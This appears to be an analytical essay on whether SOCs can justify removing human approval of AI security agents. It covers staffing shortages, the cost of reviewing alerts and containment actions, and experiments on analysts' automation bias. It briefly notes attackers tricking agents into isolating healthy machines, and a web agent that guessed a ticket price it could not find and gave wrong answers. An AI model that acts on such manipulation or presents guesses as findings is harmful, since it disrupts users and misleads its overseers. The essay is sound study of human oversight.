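A shortage of analysts can mean that there are too few people to hire, that current staff lack the right skills, or that the employer won't pay for more staff. People who argue from scarcity treat these as one problem, but they have different remedies and different consequences for whether people can review what agents do.

| What is short | Signs of it | Remedy | Can people still review agents? |
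|---|---|---|---|
| People | Well-paid jobs stay open for months and pay rises quickly | Train newcomers, which takes years | Some employers can outbid others, but the field as a whole cannot review everything at any price |
| Skills | Jobs are filled, but staff cannot handle the harder cases | Training, and time away from the queue to do it | Yes, but reviewers will miss more until they have trained |
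| Money for salaries | Candidates exist, but hiring is frozen | A larger staffing budget or an outside service | Yes, if the organization decides to pay |

The evidence that there are too few junior analysts is weak. In SANS's workforce survey, only 4% of organizations said entry-level jobs were the hardest to fill, and 63% usually filled them within three months. Raises don't suggest that employers are competing hard for staff either. In ISC2's 2025 study, 20% of respondents had received no raise in the past year, and 57% had received a raise of 1% to 9%.

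The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Insights on Entry-Level Cyber Workforce Preparedness* reports that employers struggle to find entry-level candidates with the right mix of technical knowledge, experience and communication skills. This is a skills problem, and employers cause part of it. In NIST's *Preparing Tomorrow's Workforce* (2026), a set of webinar slides, the labor-market analyst Will Markow calls the talent pipeline "clogged" because employers ask newcomers for too much education and experience. He estimates that dropping the bachelor's degree requirement from a sample security job saves $16,000 and enlarges the pool of entry-level candidates by 61%, so an employer that has not tried this has little basis for claiming that there is nobody to hire.

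In SANS's workforce survey, 55% of organizations needed six months or more to fill a job requiring 10 to 15 years of experience, and 38% needed more than a year to fill one requiring over 15 years. Money alone will not fix this quickly, because new staff need at least a decade to gain that much experience.

This supports the most persuasive version of the argument from scarcity. If agents handle the routine alerts, the cases left for people will be harder, and reviewing them will take the experienced analysts who are hardest to hire. But not every approval needs one of them. A junior analyst can check whether a laptop belongs to someone in the middle of a client presentation before the agent isolates it, though deciding whether an unusual login from an administrator's account is an attack may well need someone senior.

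Agents could also make experienced analysts scarcer. Junior analysts have traditionally learned by working through the routine alerts that agents now handle. James Lyne, the SANS Institute's chief executive, warned in the institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) that if too few people learn the foundations now, there will be no senior staff later. A company that closes its entry-level jobs because agents can do the work may be unable, in ten years, to hire anyone who can supervise them. This is still a forecast, because the survey data show changing tasks and SANS itself calls the effect on junior staff an emerging hypothesis.

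The evidence for a skills shortage is stronger than the evidence for a shortage of people. SANS asked organizations in its workforce survey to choose between a skills gap in their current team and an inability to hire enough people, and 60% chose the skills gap. Many teams have both problems, but the question didn't let them say so. SANS and ISC2 both offer security certifications, so they have a commercial reason to describe the problem as one of skills. Their findings about budgets serve that interest less directly, since a company without money can't buy training either.

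If a skills shortage leaves analysts unable to tell a real attack from a harmless event, their approval adds little safety, so there is less reason to worry about losing it. But, as Slankamenac pointed out, a team without experienced people cannot review the agent's work either. Crowley considers the biggest AI risk in a SOC to be an analyst who trusts a bad tool. Training helps with both problems, but removing the approval step doesn't help with either.

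Money explains much of the remaining shortage. When SANS asked for the main obstacle to closing skills gaps, 36% of organizations named budget, 21% a lack of time, and only 17% a lack of qualified candidates. The question covered skills in general, not SOC analysts specifically, but the answers are consistent with the hiring freezes in ISC2's study and the headcount limits in the SOC survey. Many organizations appear to be choosing not to pay for more human review, which may be reasonable if the review costs more than it is worth. To show that, a company would have to compare the cost of reviewers with the cost of the mistakes they catch, which it can avoid doing by citing a shortage figure like 4.8 million.

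### Thin teams are real whatever the cause

A SOC manager whose hiring is frozen faces the same queue of alerts as one who cannot find candidates. In ISC2's 2025 study, 47% of respondents often felt overwhelmed by their workload, and 32% blamed staff and skills shortages for overwork. In SANS's workforce survey, 61% of organizations reported that stress in their security teams had risen over two years, most commonly because of workload and understaffing. Nearly every team Lyne meets is "running some version of 100%."

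A manager with four analysts and no permission to hire a fifth has to decide which work goes undone, and confirming verdicts that alerts are harmless is the obvious candidate.

The manager who decides to drop human review often did not cause the shortage and treats the headcount as fixed. The executives who set the headcount may never learn that they have also decided how much human review the agents get. Crowley found that 35% of executives work where management sometimes overrides the SOC's funding recommendations. If a manager removes an approval step because of a hiring freeze, the executives should know why, and the SOC should reconsider the step when the freeze ends. The expiry dates in Zeltser's table of permissions would be one way to arrange this. A SOC that justifies the same change with a global talent shortage has no obvious date on which to reconsider it.

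Teams are also short-staffed partly because people leave. In the SOC survey, 26% of respondents named meaningful work as the most effective way to keep staff, 24% named career progression, and only 14% named money. Agents that take over repetitive triage could therefore help a SOC keep its analysts, as vendors promise, but this depends on how the SOC uses the time saved. Analysts who spend their shifts clicking "approve" on an agent's requests have the boring job that Vodafone's Emma Smith warned about, and may well leave.

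Companies can also outsource the work instead of hiring more analysts or removing human approval. According to Crowley, around-the-clock monitoring is among the functions SOCs most often outsource, either to cover nights and weekends or to do the first screening of alerts. In ISC2's 2025 study, 20% of respondents said their organizations were outsourcing work to make up for missing skills. Outside analysts who approve containment overnight would need authority under the contract and enough knowledge of the company's systems to judge each request. A company under a hiring freeze may find it easier to get a service contract approved than a night shift.

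## What human review costs per alert and per action

A team that cannot hire can still do some human review. Approving containment actions should cost far less than checking every verdict, because actions are much rarer than alerts, but vendors and trainers usually present only the cost of reviewing alerts.

### The 94 analysts

SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper by the investigator Mathias Fuchs, describes a mid-sized organization that receives 4,500 alerts a day. At 10 minutes each, reviewing them would take 750 hours a day, or nearly 94 eight-hour shifts without breaks. Because alerts also arrive at weekends, keeping up would take about 131 people working 40-hour weeks.

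The cost of an alert is the time an analyst spends on it multiplied by the analyst's hourly cost. If an analyst costs $60 an hour in pay, benefits and overheads (a rate assumed here because it works out to $1 a minute), each alert costs $10 and the year's alerts cost about $16 million. Hardly any mid-sized company pays that much, because most alerts go unopened. An agent that investigates every alert therefore saves such a company far less than $16 million.

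TandemTrace sponsored Fuchs's work, and the paper uses the company's AI product as its illustration. But Fuchs wants software to investigate and analysts to keep authority over decisions, and he does not use the calculation to argue against human approval.

The alert count is less reliable than the arithmetic. Activant Capital's *The Long Road to Automating the SOC*, an investor's paper, attributes the figure of 4,500 a day to a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection software. The 4,484 alerts a day that Mohsin and colleagues cite are probably the same finding before rounding. Fuchs's own abstract says "upwards of 3,000", which would need about 63 shifts. The paper also cites the SANS 2025 SOC survey for the finding that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, but the published survey report contains no such figure.

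### How many alerts, and how long each one takes

Vectra AI (2026) has since surveyed 1,450 security staff and managers. According to Techzine, the survey found 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 in 2024. The time spent on triage did not fall.

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a far lower number for the typical organization. In its survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, conducted by Prophet Security, which sells an AI agent for SOCs, the median organization received roughly 100 alerts a day. The mean was close to 1,000 because a few very large organizations pull it up. Prophet's survey of 282 respondents the year before found about 500 alerts a day at smaller companies and 3,000 at those with more than 20,000 employees, according to Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI*.

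A Ponemon Institute survey for Crogl, another seller of AI for SOCs, found an average of 4,330 alerts a day. CIO Dive puts the sample at 649 practitioners in North America. The Hacker News (2026) describes a count of 25 million actual alerts, which came to about 450,000 a year for the average organization, or 1,230 a day. VentureBeat gives 10,000 a day without citing a source.

Investigation times vary nearly as much. Kohgadai's respondents reported a median of about 45 minutes and a mean of about 75 for a thorough investigation. A SANS Institute briefing on Dropzone AI's product puts the average for human analysts at 25 minutes, and VentureBeat reports 20 to 40. Fuchs assumes 10 minutes.

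| Source of the alert volume | Alerts a day | Shifts at 10 minutes each | Shifts at 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohgadai, median | 100 | 2 | 9 |
| Kohgadai, mean | 1,000 | 21 | 94 |
| The Hacker News | 1,230 | 26 | 115 |
| Techzine, on Vectra's survey | 2,992 | 62 | 281 |
| CIO Dive, on Ponemon's survey | 4,330 | 90 | 406 |
| SANS Institute | 4,500 | 94 | 422 |
| VentureBeat | 10,000 | 208 | 938 |

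The published inputs therefore give estimates ranging from two analysts to more than 900. Some of the spread is real, since a bank has more computers than a law firm, but some arises because respondents estimate from memory and may not mean the same thing by an alert. One SOC may count every notice from every tool, while another may count only the cases left after software has merged the duplicates.

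TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that the average organization in Ponemon's survey had seven people managing alerts and investigated 37% of them, about 1,600 a day. If all seven worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing else, they would have about two minutes of staff time per alert. Either software did most of the investigating, or people often gave alerts only a brief look.

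Many alerts need only a brief look. Kaspersky's *Anatomy of a Cyber World* (2026) gives counts from the Russian security company's own service, which monitors other organizations' systems. The service generated about 400,000 alerts in 2025, and software resolved 24% of them. Analysts handled the other 300,000 or so, dismissed around 87% as needing no action and investigated some 39,000 further. If a dismissal takes two minutes and a full investigation takes Kohgadai's median of 45, analysts spend an average of 7.6 minutes per alert they handle. With Kohgadai's mean of 75 minutes, the average is 11.5. So Fuchs's 10 minutes is a fair average for a whole queue, and the right-hand column of the table overstates the work for most SOCs.

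If each alert takes 10 minutes to review, the median organization in Prophet's survey needs only about three full-time people to look at every alert, weekends included. Many organizations could pay for that. The claim that organizations can't review every alert holds for the large ones that pull up the mean, but is doubtful for the typical one.

### The approval step alone

Containment approvals need a separate calculation. Suppose 1% of Fuchs's 4,500 alerts lead an agent to propose a containment action, and an analyst takes five minutes to approve or refuse each one. That makes 45 decisions and 3.75 hours of work a day, about half of one person's shift. If 10% of alerts lead to a proposal, the work rises to 37.5 hours a day, or nearly five shifts. The percentages and the five minutes are assumptions.

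Published ratios of alerts to confirmed threats can replace the percentages, although each provider counts from a different starting point.

In 2025, Kaspersky reported about 21,000 incidents to its customers, or 5% of its alerts, and it reports only those that require customer action. Only 3.8% of these incidents were high severity, meaning an attack by a human operator or malware with a potentially significant effect. Orange Cyberdefense's *Security Navigator 2026* lists 139,373 potential incidents across 15 monitoring centers between October 2024 and August 2025, of which 19,053 (13.7%) were confirmed. The company had already filtered its event logs to identify the potential incidents, so that rate is too high to apply to raw alerts. Nearly 45% of the confirmed incidents were misuse, such as an employee breaking the rules, which seldom calls for isolating a computer.

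At the low end, *What We Learned from Analyzing Millions of Alerts* (Chu, 2026) reports that less than 0.1% of the detections Vectra examined were real threats. The Hacker News reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity alerts, or about 54 threats a year per organization. Those numbers imply about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, or 1.2% of the average organization's alerts, which is close to the assumed 1%.

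| Basis for the share of alerts that lead to a proposed action | Share | Approvals a day, from 4,500 alerts | Hours a day at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu, real threats | Under 0.1% | Under 5 | Under 0.4 |
| Kaspersky, high-severity incidents | 0.2% | 9 | 0.75 |
| Assumption, low | 1% | 45 | 3.75 |
| The Hacker News, implied incidents | 1.2% | 54 | 4.5 |
| Kaspersky, all reported incidents | 5% | 236 | 20 |
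| Assumption, high | 10% | 450 | 37.5 |
| Orange Cyberdefense, confirmed incidents | 13.7% | 617 | 51 |

Even in the bottom row, approval time is about 7% of the 750 hours Fuchs calculated for reviewing every alert. In the rows that seem most realistic for serious containment, approval takes a few hours a day or less. Kaspersky's 21,000 incidents came to about 58 a day across all its customers, so at five minutes each, approvals would have taken those customers less than five hours a day in total.

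Agents also propose actions against harmless activity, and these can outnumber the justified ones. The small models that Eilertsen and colleagues tested judged harmless logs malicious in 2 of 400 runs, a rate of 0.5%. At 4,500 alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless, that rate gives about 22 mistaken proposals. If Chu's ratio holds, fewer than five proposals a day would be justified, so more than 80% of those reaching the approver would be wrong, even though the agent is right about 99.5% of harmless activity. Ndichu and colleagues call this base-rate problem a main cause of alert fatigue. The extra approvals take under two hours a day, which is manageable, but an approver who accepted every proposal would mostly be cutting off innocent people.

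An agent that escalates too often can use up the time it saves. SC Media's *New 2026 Agentic SecOps Report* (2026) gives the example of a SOC that used to process 200 alerts and make 50 decisions a day. With AI it processes 2,000 alerts, closes 1,700 automatically and sends 300 to people, who now make six times as many decisions. At five minutes each, those 300 decisions take 25 hours. If analysts have to investigate each alert from the start, at Kohgadai's median of 45 minutes, the work takes 225 hours.

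Some actions happen too often for people to approve each one at any realistic speed. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, covers the nine-person SOC of a US supercomputing center, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. At least 27% of the alerts were failed attack attempts. If an analyst had to approve a block after each one, even the quietest days would bring about 6,500 requests and, at about five minutes each, 540 hours of work, although many requests would concern the same attacker. Since 2020 the center's software has blocked the internet addresses involved in a subset of these alerts without human approval. Over the four years of alerts studied, the center suffered 11 successful attacks, few enough that its staff could have approved every containment action against them with little extra work.

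### Covering the night

Staffing one approver position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. Holidays, illness and training bring the number closer to five.

At $60 an hour, a permanently staffed seat costs about $526,000 a year whether the agent proposes 45 actions a day or one a week. At 45 a day, each approval costs $32 and the approver is busy 16% of the time. At one a week, each costs about $10,000. The burden is greatest for small teams. Crowley (2025) found in the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* that a full team most often has 2 to 10 people, and recommends that organizations plan for 10. One permanent seat takes 42% of a ten-person team. Kohgadai found that 18% of SOCs have fewer than five full-time analysts, and staffing one seat would take every analyst they have.

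How much of that cost is due to approval depends on whether the SOC already has analysts working at night. In Crowley's 2025 survey, 79% of SOCs already ran around the clock. If an analyst is there anyway, approving an isolation takes five minutes, and dropping the approval step does not save the analyst's salary. A SOC that closes at six in the evening would have to pay for night coverage to keep approval, so the temptation to let the agent act alone is much stronger.

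Moving to on-the-loop supervision would not remove that expense, because someone still has to be awake to watch. A small company that drops approval to avoid paying for a night shift is running its agent out-of-the-loop until morning, whatever the official policy is. That may be sensible for some actions, but the company should choose it knowingly.

Having someone on call costs much less than staffing a seat, but responses are slower. Even on staffed teams, Kohgadai's respondents reported a median of 23 minutes and a mean of 55 between an alert firing and an analyst picking it up.

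### When approval is worth its cost

These costs can go into a rule for deciding when to keep an approval step. Take one proposed action and let:

- p be the chance that the action is wrong
- L be the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- r be the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action
- c be the cost of the reviewer's time
- d be the cost of the delay when the attack is real.

Without approval, the expected loss from a wrong action is p × L. With approval, the organization pays c for the reviewer, still suffers the wrong actions that the reviewer misses, p × (1 − r) × L, and pays for the delay whenever the action was right, (1 − p) × d. Approval is cheaper when the total with it is smaller than the total without it, which simplifies to:

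Keep approval while c + (1 − p) × d < p × r × L

The left side is the cost of approval, and the right side is the harm it prevents. A reviewer who sometimes refuses a correct action adds to the left side. All the numbers in the two examples below are assumptions. One is that the reviewer catches 70% of wrong actions, a rate that only experiments on analysts can check.

Isolating one employee's laptop is reversible. Suppose the agent is wrong 20% of the time, and a wrong isolation costs $200 in lost work and help-desk time before someone reconnects the machine. Approval then prevents 0.2 × 0.7 × $200, or $28, of harm on average. The reviewer's five minutes cost $5, so approval is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than about $29 per real attack. If an intruder who spreads to other machines would do $100,000 of damage, a delay that raises the chance of spreading by just 0.03 percentage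 points cancels the benefit. CrowdStrike's average time from first foothold to spread is 29 minutes, so a 23-minute wait very probably raises the chance by more than that, and the agent should isolate the laptop at once and tell someone.

The disruptive action is taking an order-processing server off the network. Suppose a mistaken isolation stops sales for four hours at $50,000 an hour, a loss of $200,000. A senior analyst spends half an hour on the decision, which costs $30. If the attack is real, that delay raises the chance that it spreads and does $1 million in damage by two percentage points, an expected loss of $20,000. With the same 20% error rate, approval prevents $28,000 of expected harm and costs about $16,000, so the company should keep it.

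That result doesn't hold if the reviewer catches fewer than 40% of mistakes, if the agent is wrong less than about one time in eight, or if a request made at night waits until morning. If the wait raises the chance of spreading by 20 percentage points, the delay costs $200,000, and letting the agent act alone is better than leaving the server connected for hours. But an on-call analyst who answers within half an hour is better than either, by about $12,000 per proposed isolation. The savings from a few such proposals a year would pay for a good deal of on-call time.

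Organizations that use the rule should measure p on proposed actions. An agent's overall accuracy, which vendors are likely to quote, is a poor guide to p. If more than 80% of proposals are wrong, as in the example with 22 false ones a day, human approval is worthwhile even for laptop isolations unless the delay costs more than about $670 per real attack, though fixing the agent would be better. The error rate can also change suddenly, because an attacker may try to trick an agent into isolating healthy machines. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS research paper on this kind of manipulation, calls for limits on what automated containment can touch. The rule treats mistakes as separate events, so it understates the danger of one trick that takes down fifty servers.

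The same reasoning applies to verdicts, but the chance of a loss is much smaller and the loss much larger. At the 0.01% attack rate that Yang and colleagues measured, an agent that misses 3.1% of attack alerts, as Tsegai and colleagues' improved system did, would wrongly close about three attack alerts in every million alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's 2024 estimate of $4.88 million for the average breach. If each missed attack led to a breach of that size, a reviewer who catches 70% of these mistakes would prevent about $10.60 of harm per alert. Ten minutes of review costs $10, so checking every alert would save only slightly more than it costs.

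The supercomputing center's figures work out to more than a thousand alerts per successful attack, and noticing one of them may be enough to catch the attack. If the agent wrongly closed all thousand, a random check of 1% of closed cases would still include about ten. Reviewing a sample is therefore much better value than reviewing everything, at least against noisy attacks. But the sample would probably miss an intruder who set off only two alerts, and the center's network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks.

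### Cheaper ways to save the same time

In Fuchs's example, 45 approvals a day take as long as investigating 23 alerts. Preventing 23 needless alerts out of 4,500 would therefore save as much analyst time as abolishing approval.

Most SOCs can probably cut some unnecessary alerts. At the supercomputing center, 49% of alerts were benign triggers. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules that monitor network traffic, identifies designs that create unnecessary work. Some rules look for something associated with an attack instead of the attack itself. Others repeat an alert without limit or cannot distinguish a successful attack from a failed one. Rules that match very general behavior also add a lot of work. One SOC that applied the study's design principles reduced its workload without losing coverage. Kaspersky's analysts do some of this tuning continuously by adding a filter whenever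 they close a false positive.

Switching off a rule because nobody has time to read its alerts is different from tuning it. In Prophet's survey, 40% of respondents had switched rules off for this reason or said they might. Doing so lowers the alert count and the apparent cost of human review, but analysts lose the chance to see some attacks.

Companies can lower the cost of staffing a night shift by sharing it. If a monitoring company spreads one permanent seat over 20 customers, each pays for about a fifth of a person instead of 4.2 people. In Crowley's 2025 survey, 183 of the 443 respondents who answered about alert triage outsourced some or all of it. A client that outsources monitoring may still need someone available to approve actions. Kaspersky's analysts, for example, recommend a response, and its software carries it out once the client approves. Kaspersky took an average of 42 minutes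 to detect and report a high-severity incident in 2025, and any wait for the client's approval adds to that.

Requiring human approval only for certain types of action saves the most time for the least risk, if the organization sorts the actions sensibly. VentureBeat recommends that agents handle triage on their own while people approve containment when severity is high. At Kaspersky's ratios, this would cut the approvals in Fuchs's example from 236 a day to 9, and the daily review time from 20 hours to 45 minutes.

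Severity is the wrong thing to sort by, however, because it mainly reflects the harm of waiting, while the rule above depends at least as much on how much damage a mistaken action would do. A severe attack on a single laptop is a reason to isolate the laptop immediately, but a minor alert on the payroll server is a reason to ask for approval first. Severity labels are also unreliable at the start of a case. The Hacker News, for example, traces some attacks to low-severity alerts.

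VentureBeat's other advice, to start with work where mistakes are recoverable, fits the arithmetic better. Its examples are sorting suspicious emails, resetting passwords and matching activity against lists of known malicious addresses and files. It suggests comparing the agent's decisions with people's for 30 days before relying on the agent. Sorting emails belongs on that list only if someone checks a sample of those the agent dismisses.

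## What experiments show about analysts reviewing AI verdicts

The cost examples in the previous section assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of an agent's mistakes. Researchers test figures like that by planting mistakes in an AI's answers and counting how many of them people notice. People catch from about 20% to more than 80% of the mistakes, and much depends on whether they see the AI's answer before they form an opinion.

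### Microsoft's trial of its email agent

The experiment closest to real SOC work deals with phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's agent for sorting the suspicious emails that employees report. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company, 58 of them with more than three years' experience and 44 with less than one.

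Each analyst went through 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported and labeled each one malicious or not malicious. They worked from screenshots, the text of the email and a list of its web addresses. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails the agent judged malicious at the front of the queue. Bono told them that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts are correct.
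- The "Blind" group (59) got the emails in the same order as the Aware group but did not know that an agent had arranged them.

The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails Bono drew from, so Bono planted some. To create a missed attack, Bono took a malicious email that the agent had caught, changed the verdict to harmless and attached an explanation from a similar harmless email. Each Aware analyst's queue had five emails marked malicious, one of them wrongly, and 20 marked harmless, one of which was an attack. This imitates an agent that catches 80% of attacks (its recall) and is right in 80% of its malicious verdicts (its precision).

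With help from an agent that makes no mistakes, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. With the planted errors and a queue in which 20% of emails are malicious, they found 3.1 times as many. Both figures assume auto-closure. The Aware analysts labeled all 25 emails, but Bono counted only their work on the emails the agent marked malicious and used the agent's verdicts for the rest.

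Auto-closure accounted for 78% to 87% of the gain, depending on the scenario, and the rest came from analysts seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. Auto-closure's large share mostly follows from how many emails analysts have to open. When 12% of reported emails are malicious, an analyst who reads everything opens about eight emails for each attack, compared with about one for an analyst who reads only what an accurate agent flags.

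Attacks found per minute is a poor measure of safety because, unlike recall, it leaves out attacks that nobody looks at. With the planted errors, recall was 70% under auto-closure and 79% in the control group. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the difference shrank to four percentage points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.497). Bono concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. But a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real loss of several points, and Bono's research question gave three points either way as an example of an acceptable change.

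### The case for auto-closure, tested

Of the 56 analysts who saw the agent's verdict, 26 (46%) missed an attack it had wrongly cleared, compared with 9 of 52 (17%) in the control group.

Bono takes this as support for auto-closure. If analysts mostly agree with the agent when it clears an email, having them read those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

Analysts who reviewed cleared emails with the verdict on the screen caught 54% of the attacks, while the control group caught 83%. Reviewing them this way is a weak check, but the review is still useful. A SOC could hide the verdict instead of dropping the review.

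Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent has 80% recall and precision. It flags 120 emails, 96 of which are real attacks, and clears the other 880, including 24 attacks. If the trial's rates carry over, these are the results for the cleared emails:

| Treatment of the 880 cleared emails | Attacks caught, of 24 | Harmless emails wrongly called malicious | Time for the first look |
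|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-closure | 0 | 0 | None |
| Review with the verdict shown | 13 | 120 | 26 hours |
| Review with the verdict hidden | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

The times come from the averages for harmless emails, 1.8 minutes in the Aware group and 2.4 in the control group. Bono's table gives these in seconds, but they match its totals for a whole queue only if they are minutes.

False alarms create work because someone has to sort them out. The control group called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, and the Aware group 14%. If a second analyst spends ten minutes on each email that the first analyst and the agent disagree about, and always judges it correctly, review of 1,000 emails takes about 49 hours with the agent's verdict shown and 88 hours with it hidden. According to Bono, large companies receive hundreds or thousands of reported emails a week, so 1,000 could be one week's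 load, and review with the verdict hidden could occupy more than two full-time analysts.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the average cost of a missed attack. The next table adds the cost of analysts' time, at the earlier rate of $60 an hour, to the losses from attacks that still get through.

| Average loss per missed attack | Auto-closure | Review, verdict shown | Review, verdict hidden |
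|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2,400 | $4,000 | $5,700 |
| $250 | $6,000 | $5,700 | $6,300 |
| $1,000 | $24,000 | $14,000 | $9,400 |
| $10,000 | $240,000 | $113,000 | $46,000 |

Auto-closure is cheapest when the average loss is below about $225, and hidden review is cheapest above about $340. Showing the analyst the verdict is cheapest only between those figures, though it is probably what most people imagine when they think of a human checking an agent.

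The average loss can be small because most missed phishing emails do no harm, since the employee who reported the email was already suspicious of it. Harm can still occur if a colleague received the same email and clicked, or if the employee opens it after hearing that it is harmless. At the $4.88 million per breach used earlier, auto-closure is cheapest only when fewer than about one missed email in 22,000 leads to a breach. A company could reasonably believe its rate is that low if it requires a physical security key to log in, but not if it relies on passwords alone.

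A company that can't spare 88 hours a week could hide the verdict on a random tenth of the cleared emails. Each week, this would take about nine hours and catch about two attacks. After two or three months, the company would also have a reasonable estimate of how many attacks the agent misses in the company's own email, which a vendor's test cannot provide.

### How far the trial's numbers can be trusted

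The catch rates are based on one planted attack per analyst. Allowing for chance, review with the verdict shown might catch between 10 and 16 of the 24 attacks, and review with it hidden between 17 and 22. Bono also doesn't report how the Blind group did on the planted errors. That comparison would have separated the effect of seeing the verdict from the effect of reaching the cleared emails after all the ones marked malicious.

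The planted errors were probably too easy to catch. Bono made them from attacks that the agent had recognized, but the attacks a real agent misses are likely to be more convincing. Analysts would then catch fewer of them with or without the verdict, and hidden review would be worth less than the tables suggest.

The scoring also affected analysts' answers. They earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one, so they would score the most by calling an email malicious whenever the chance of that was above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. This may be why the control group raised so many false alarms. The Aware analysts had heard that 95% of the agent's harmless verdicts are correct, so they had reason to start from a 5% chance that the email was malicious and needed fairly strong evidence to overrule the agent. Some of the 46% who missed the attack may have made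 a sensible bet under the rules. The same bet would be a mistake in a SOC where a missed attack does far more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

Bono's pay scheme rewarded speed as well as accuracy. Analysts in the top tenth on the two combined earned $85, while those outside the top 30% earned $35 for honest work. Real analysts also work under time pressure, so this is less artificial than it sounds.

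### When the agent wrongly raises the alarm

The trial found no sign that analysts simply accepted malicious verdicts. The Aware group spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 for the control group. When the agent wrongly marked a harmless email as malicious, 54% of the Aware analysts agreed, but these emails were hard to judge, and 48% of the control group also called them malicious without seeing any verdict. The difference was not statistically significant.

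This is the closest the trial comes to containment, because an approver's main job is to stop actions based on wrong malicious verdicts. The Aware analysts stopped 46% of them, well below the 70% assumed in the earlier cost examples but above the 40% needed to justify approval for the order-processing server. The comparison is loose, since each analyst saw only one such email and nobody had to decide whether to disconnect anything. A person approving an isolation can also refuse because the timing is bad or the machine is too important, even if the verdict is right.

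The trial gives some reason to keep people checking malicious verdicts, where the agent's opinion did not seem to distort their judgment, but less reason to have them check harmless verdicts while they can see the agent's answer.

### The Dropzone study

A second experiment with security staff gives more support for keeping people involved. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, compared staff who used Dropzone AI's agent to investigate alerts with staff who investigated them by hand. Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study. The Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good security practice in cloud computing and AI, says the company had no influence on the content.

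The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to investigate two alerts with or without an AI agent. One alert was about a storage area in Amazon's cloud, and the other was about failed logins to Microsoft's account system. Researchers scored the answers against model investigations written by experts. The group using the agent was 45% faster and 22% more accurate on the first alert, and 61% faster and 29% more accurate on the second.

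Analysts working by hand wrote reports with 27% less detail on the second alert than on the first, while the group using the agent kept up its level of detail. The Alliance attributes this to the agent protecting analysts from fatigue. But two alerts are a small workload, and the second may have needed less explanation.

If these results hold in practice, they weaken the argument that analyst shortages justify removing human approval. An investigation that takes 45 minutes, the median in Prophet Security's survey, would take 18 to 25 minutes with the agent, so the same analysts could investigate roughly twice as many alerts and still make the decisions themselves.

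The study gives little evidence on whether analysts catch an agent's mistakes. Its seven measures include speed, accuracy and confidence, but not how often participants overruled a wrong answer. It also left out the cases an agent clears. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the report as covering escalated alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding." In Microsoft's trial, too, analysts handled malicious verdicts well.

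Independent evidence from working SOCs is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies of AI alert screening by the quality of their evidence and found that only a few came from production use. They classified an earlier randomized trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant as vendor or preprint evidence, and the same label would fit both experiments described here.

### Automation bias outside security

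Analysts who accept a wrong verdict because a machine gave it are showing automation bias, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report* as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

In one experiment, 2,784 people labeled data with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Both conditions are likely in a SOC. An analyst can usually accept a "harmless" verdict with one click, but disagreeing means opening an investigation. In the Dropzone study, 94% of participants said their view of AI in security had become more positive after using it.

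Wrong AI suggestions can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If security is similar, a SOC needs its senior analysts to review AI verdicts.

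Some researchers think that experiments exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting the bias used online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Studies in which experts did something close to their normal work found much weaker effects or none. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) more broadly criticizes controlled research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks.

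Microsoft's trial partly answers this objection, because its participants were professionals doing a familiar job. They showed no clear bias toward malicious verdicts but a 29-point gap on harmless ones. Analysts may well examine the emails an agent flags as malicious carefully and check the rest less closely.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of language models in SOCs, practitioners raised over-reliance as a central concern.

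### Checking an agent's work from its own account

An analyst who reviews an agent's investigation usually reads a summary of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors this way. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used an agent that answers questions by browsing the web.

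In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

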